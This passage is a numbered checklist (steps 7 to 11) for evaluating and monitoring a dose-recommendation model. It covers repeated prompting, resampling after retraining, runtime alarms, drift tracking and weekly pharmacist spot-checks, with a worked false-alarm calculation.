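7. If the model is a language model, repeat and reword a subset of the prompts. Report how often it is right every time as well as how often it is right once, and count prompts instead of runs when calculating the margin of error.
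8. After fixing a fault or retraining the model, draw a new random sample, because the old one has influenced the changes. Also rerun cases that the previous version got right, since an update can introduce new errors.
9. In use, check every recommendation for low confidence, an unusual input and an unusual output before anyone acts on it. Keep the reasons for an alarm separate, so that staff know whether to check the recorded weight or the dose.
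10. Track the four cells' shares, the number of missing values and, where possible, the disagreement between models. A change in any of these is a reason to label more cases, but not proof that the model has got worse.
11. Keep labelling a small random sample, including recommendations that raised no alarm. Suppose pharmacists check 50 a week and investigate whenever they find three or more errors. At the original error rate of 1.08%, this would cause about one false alarm a year. If the rate rose to 5%, they would have a 46% chance of noticing in any given week. If the drug's strength changed and every dose became wrong, they would notice in the first week, even though no patient's weight and no recommendation looked unusual.
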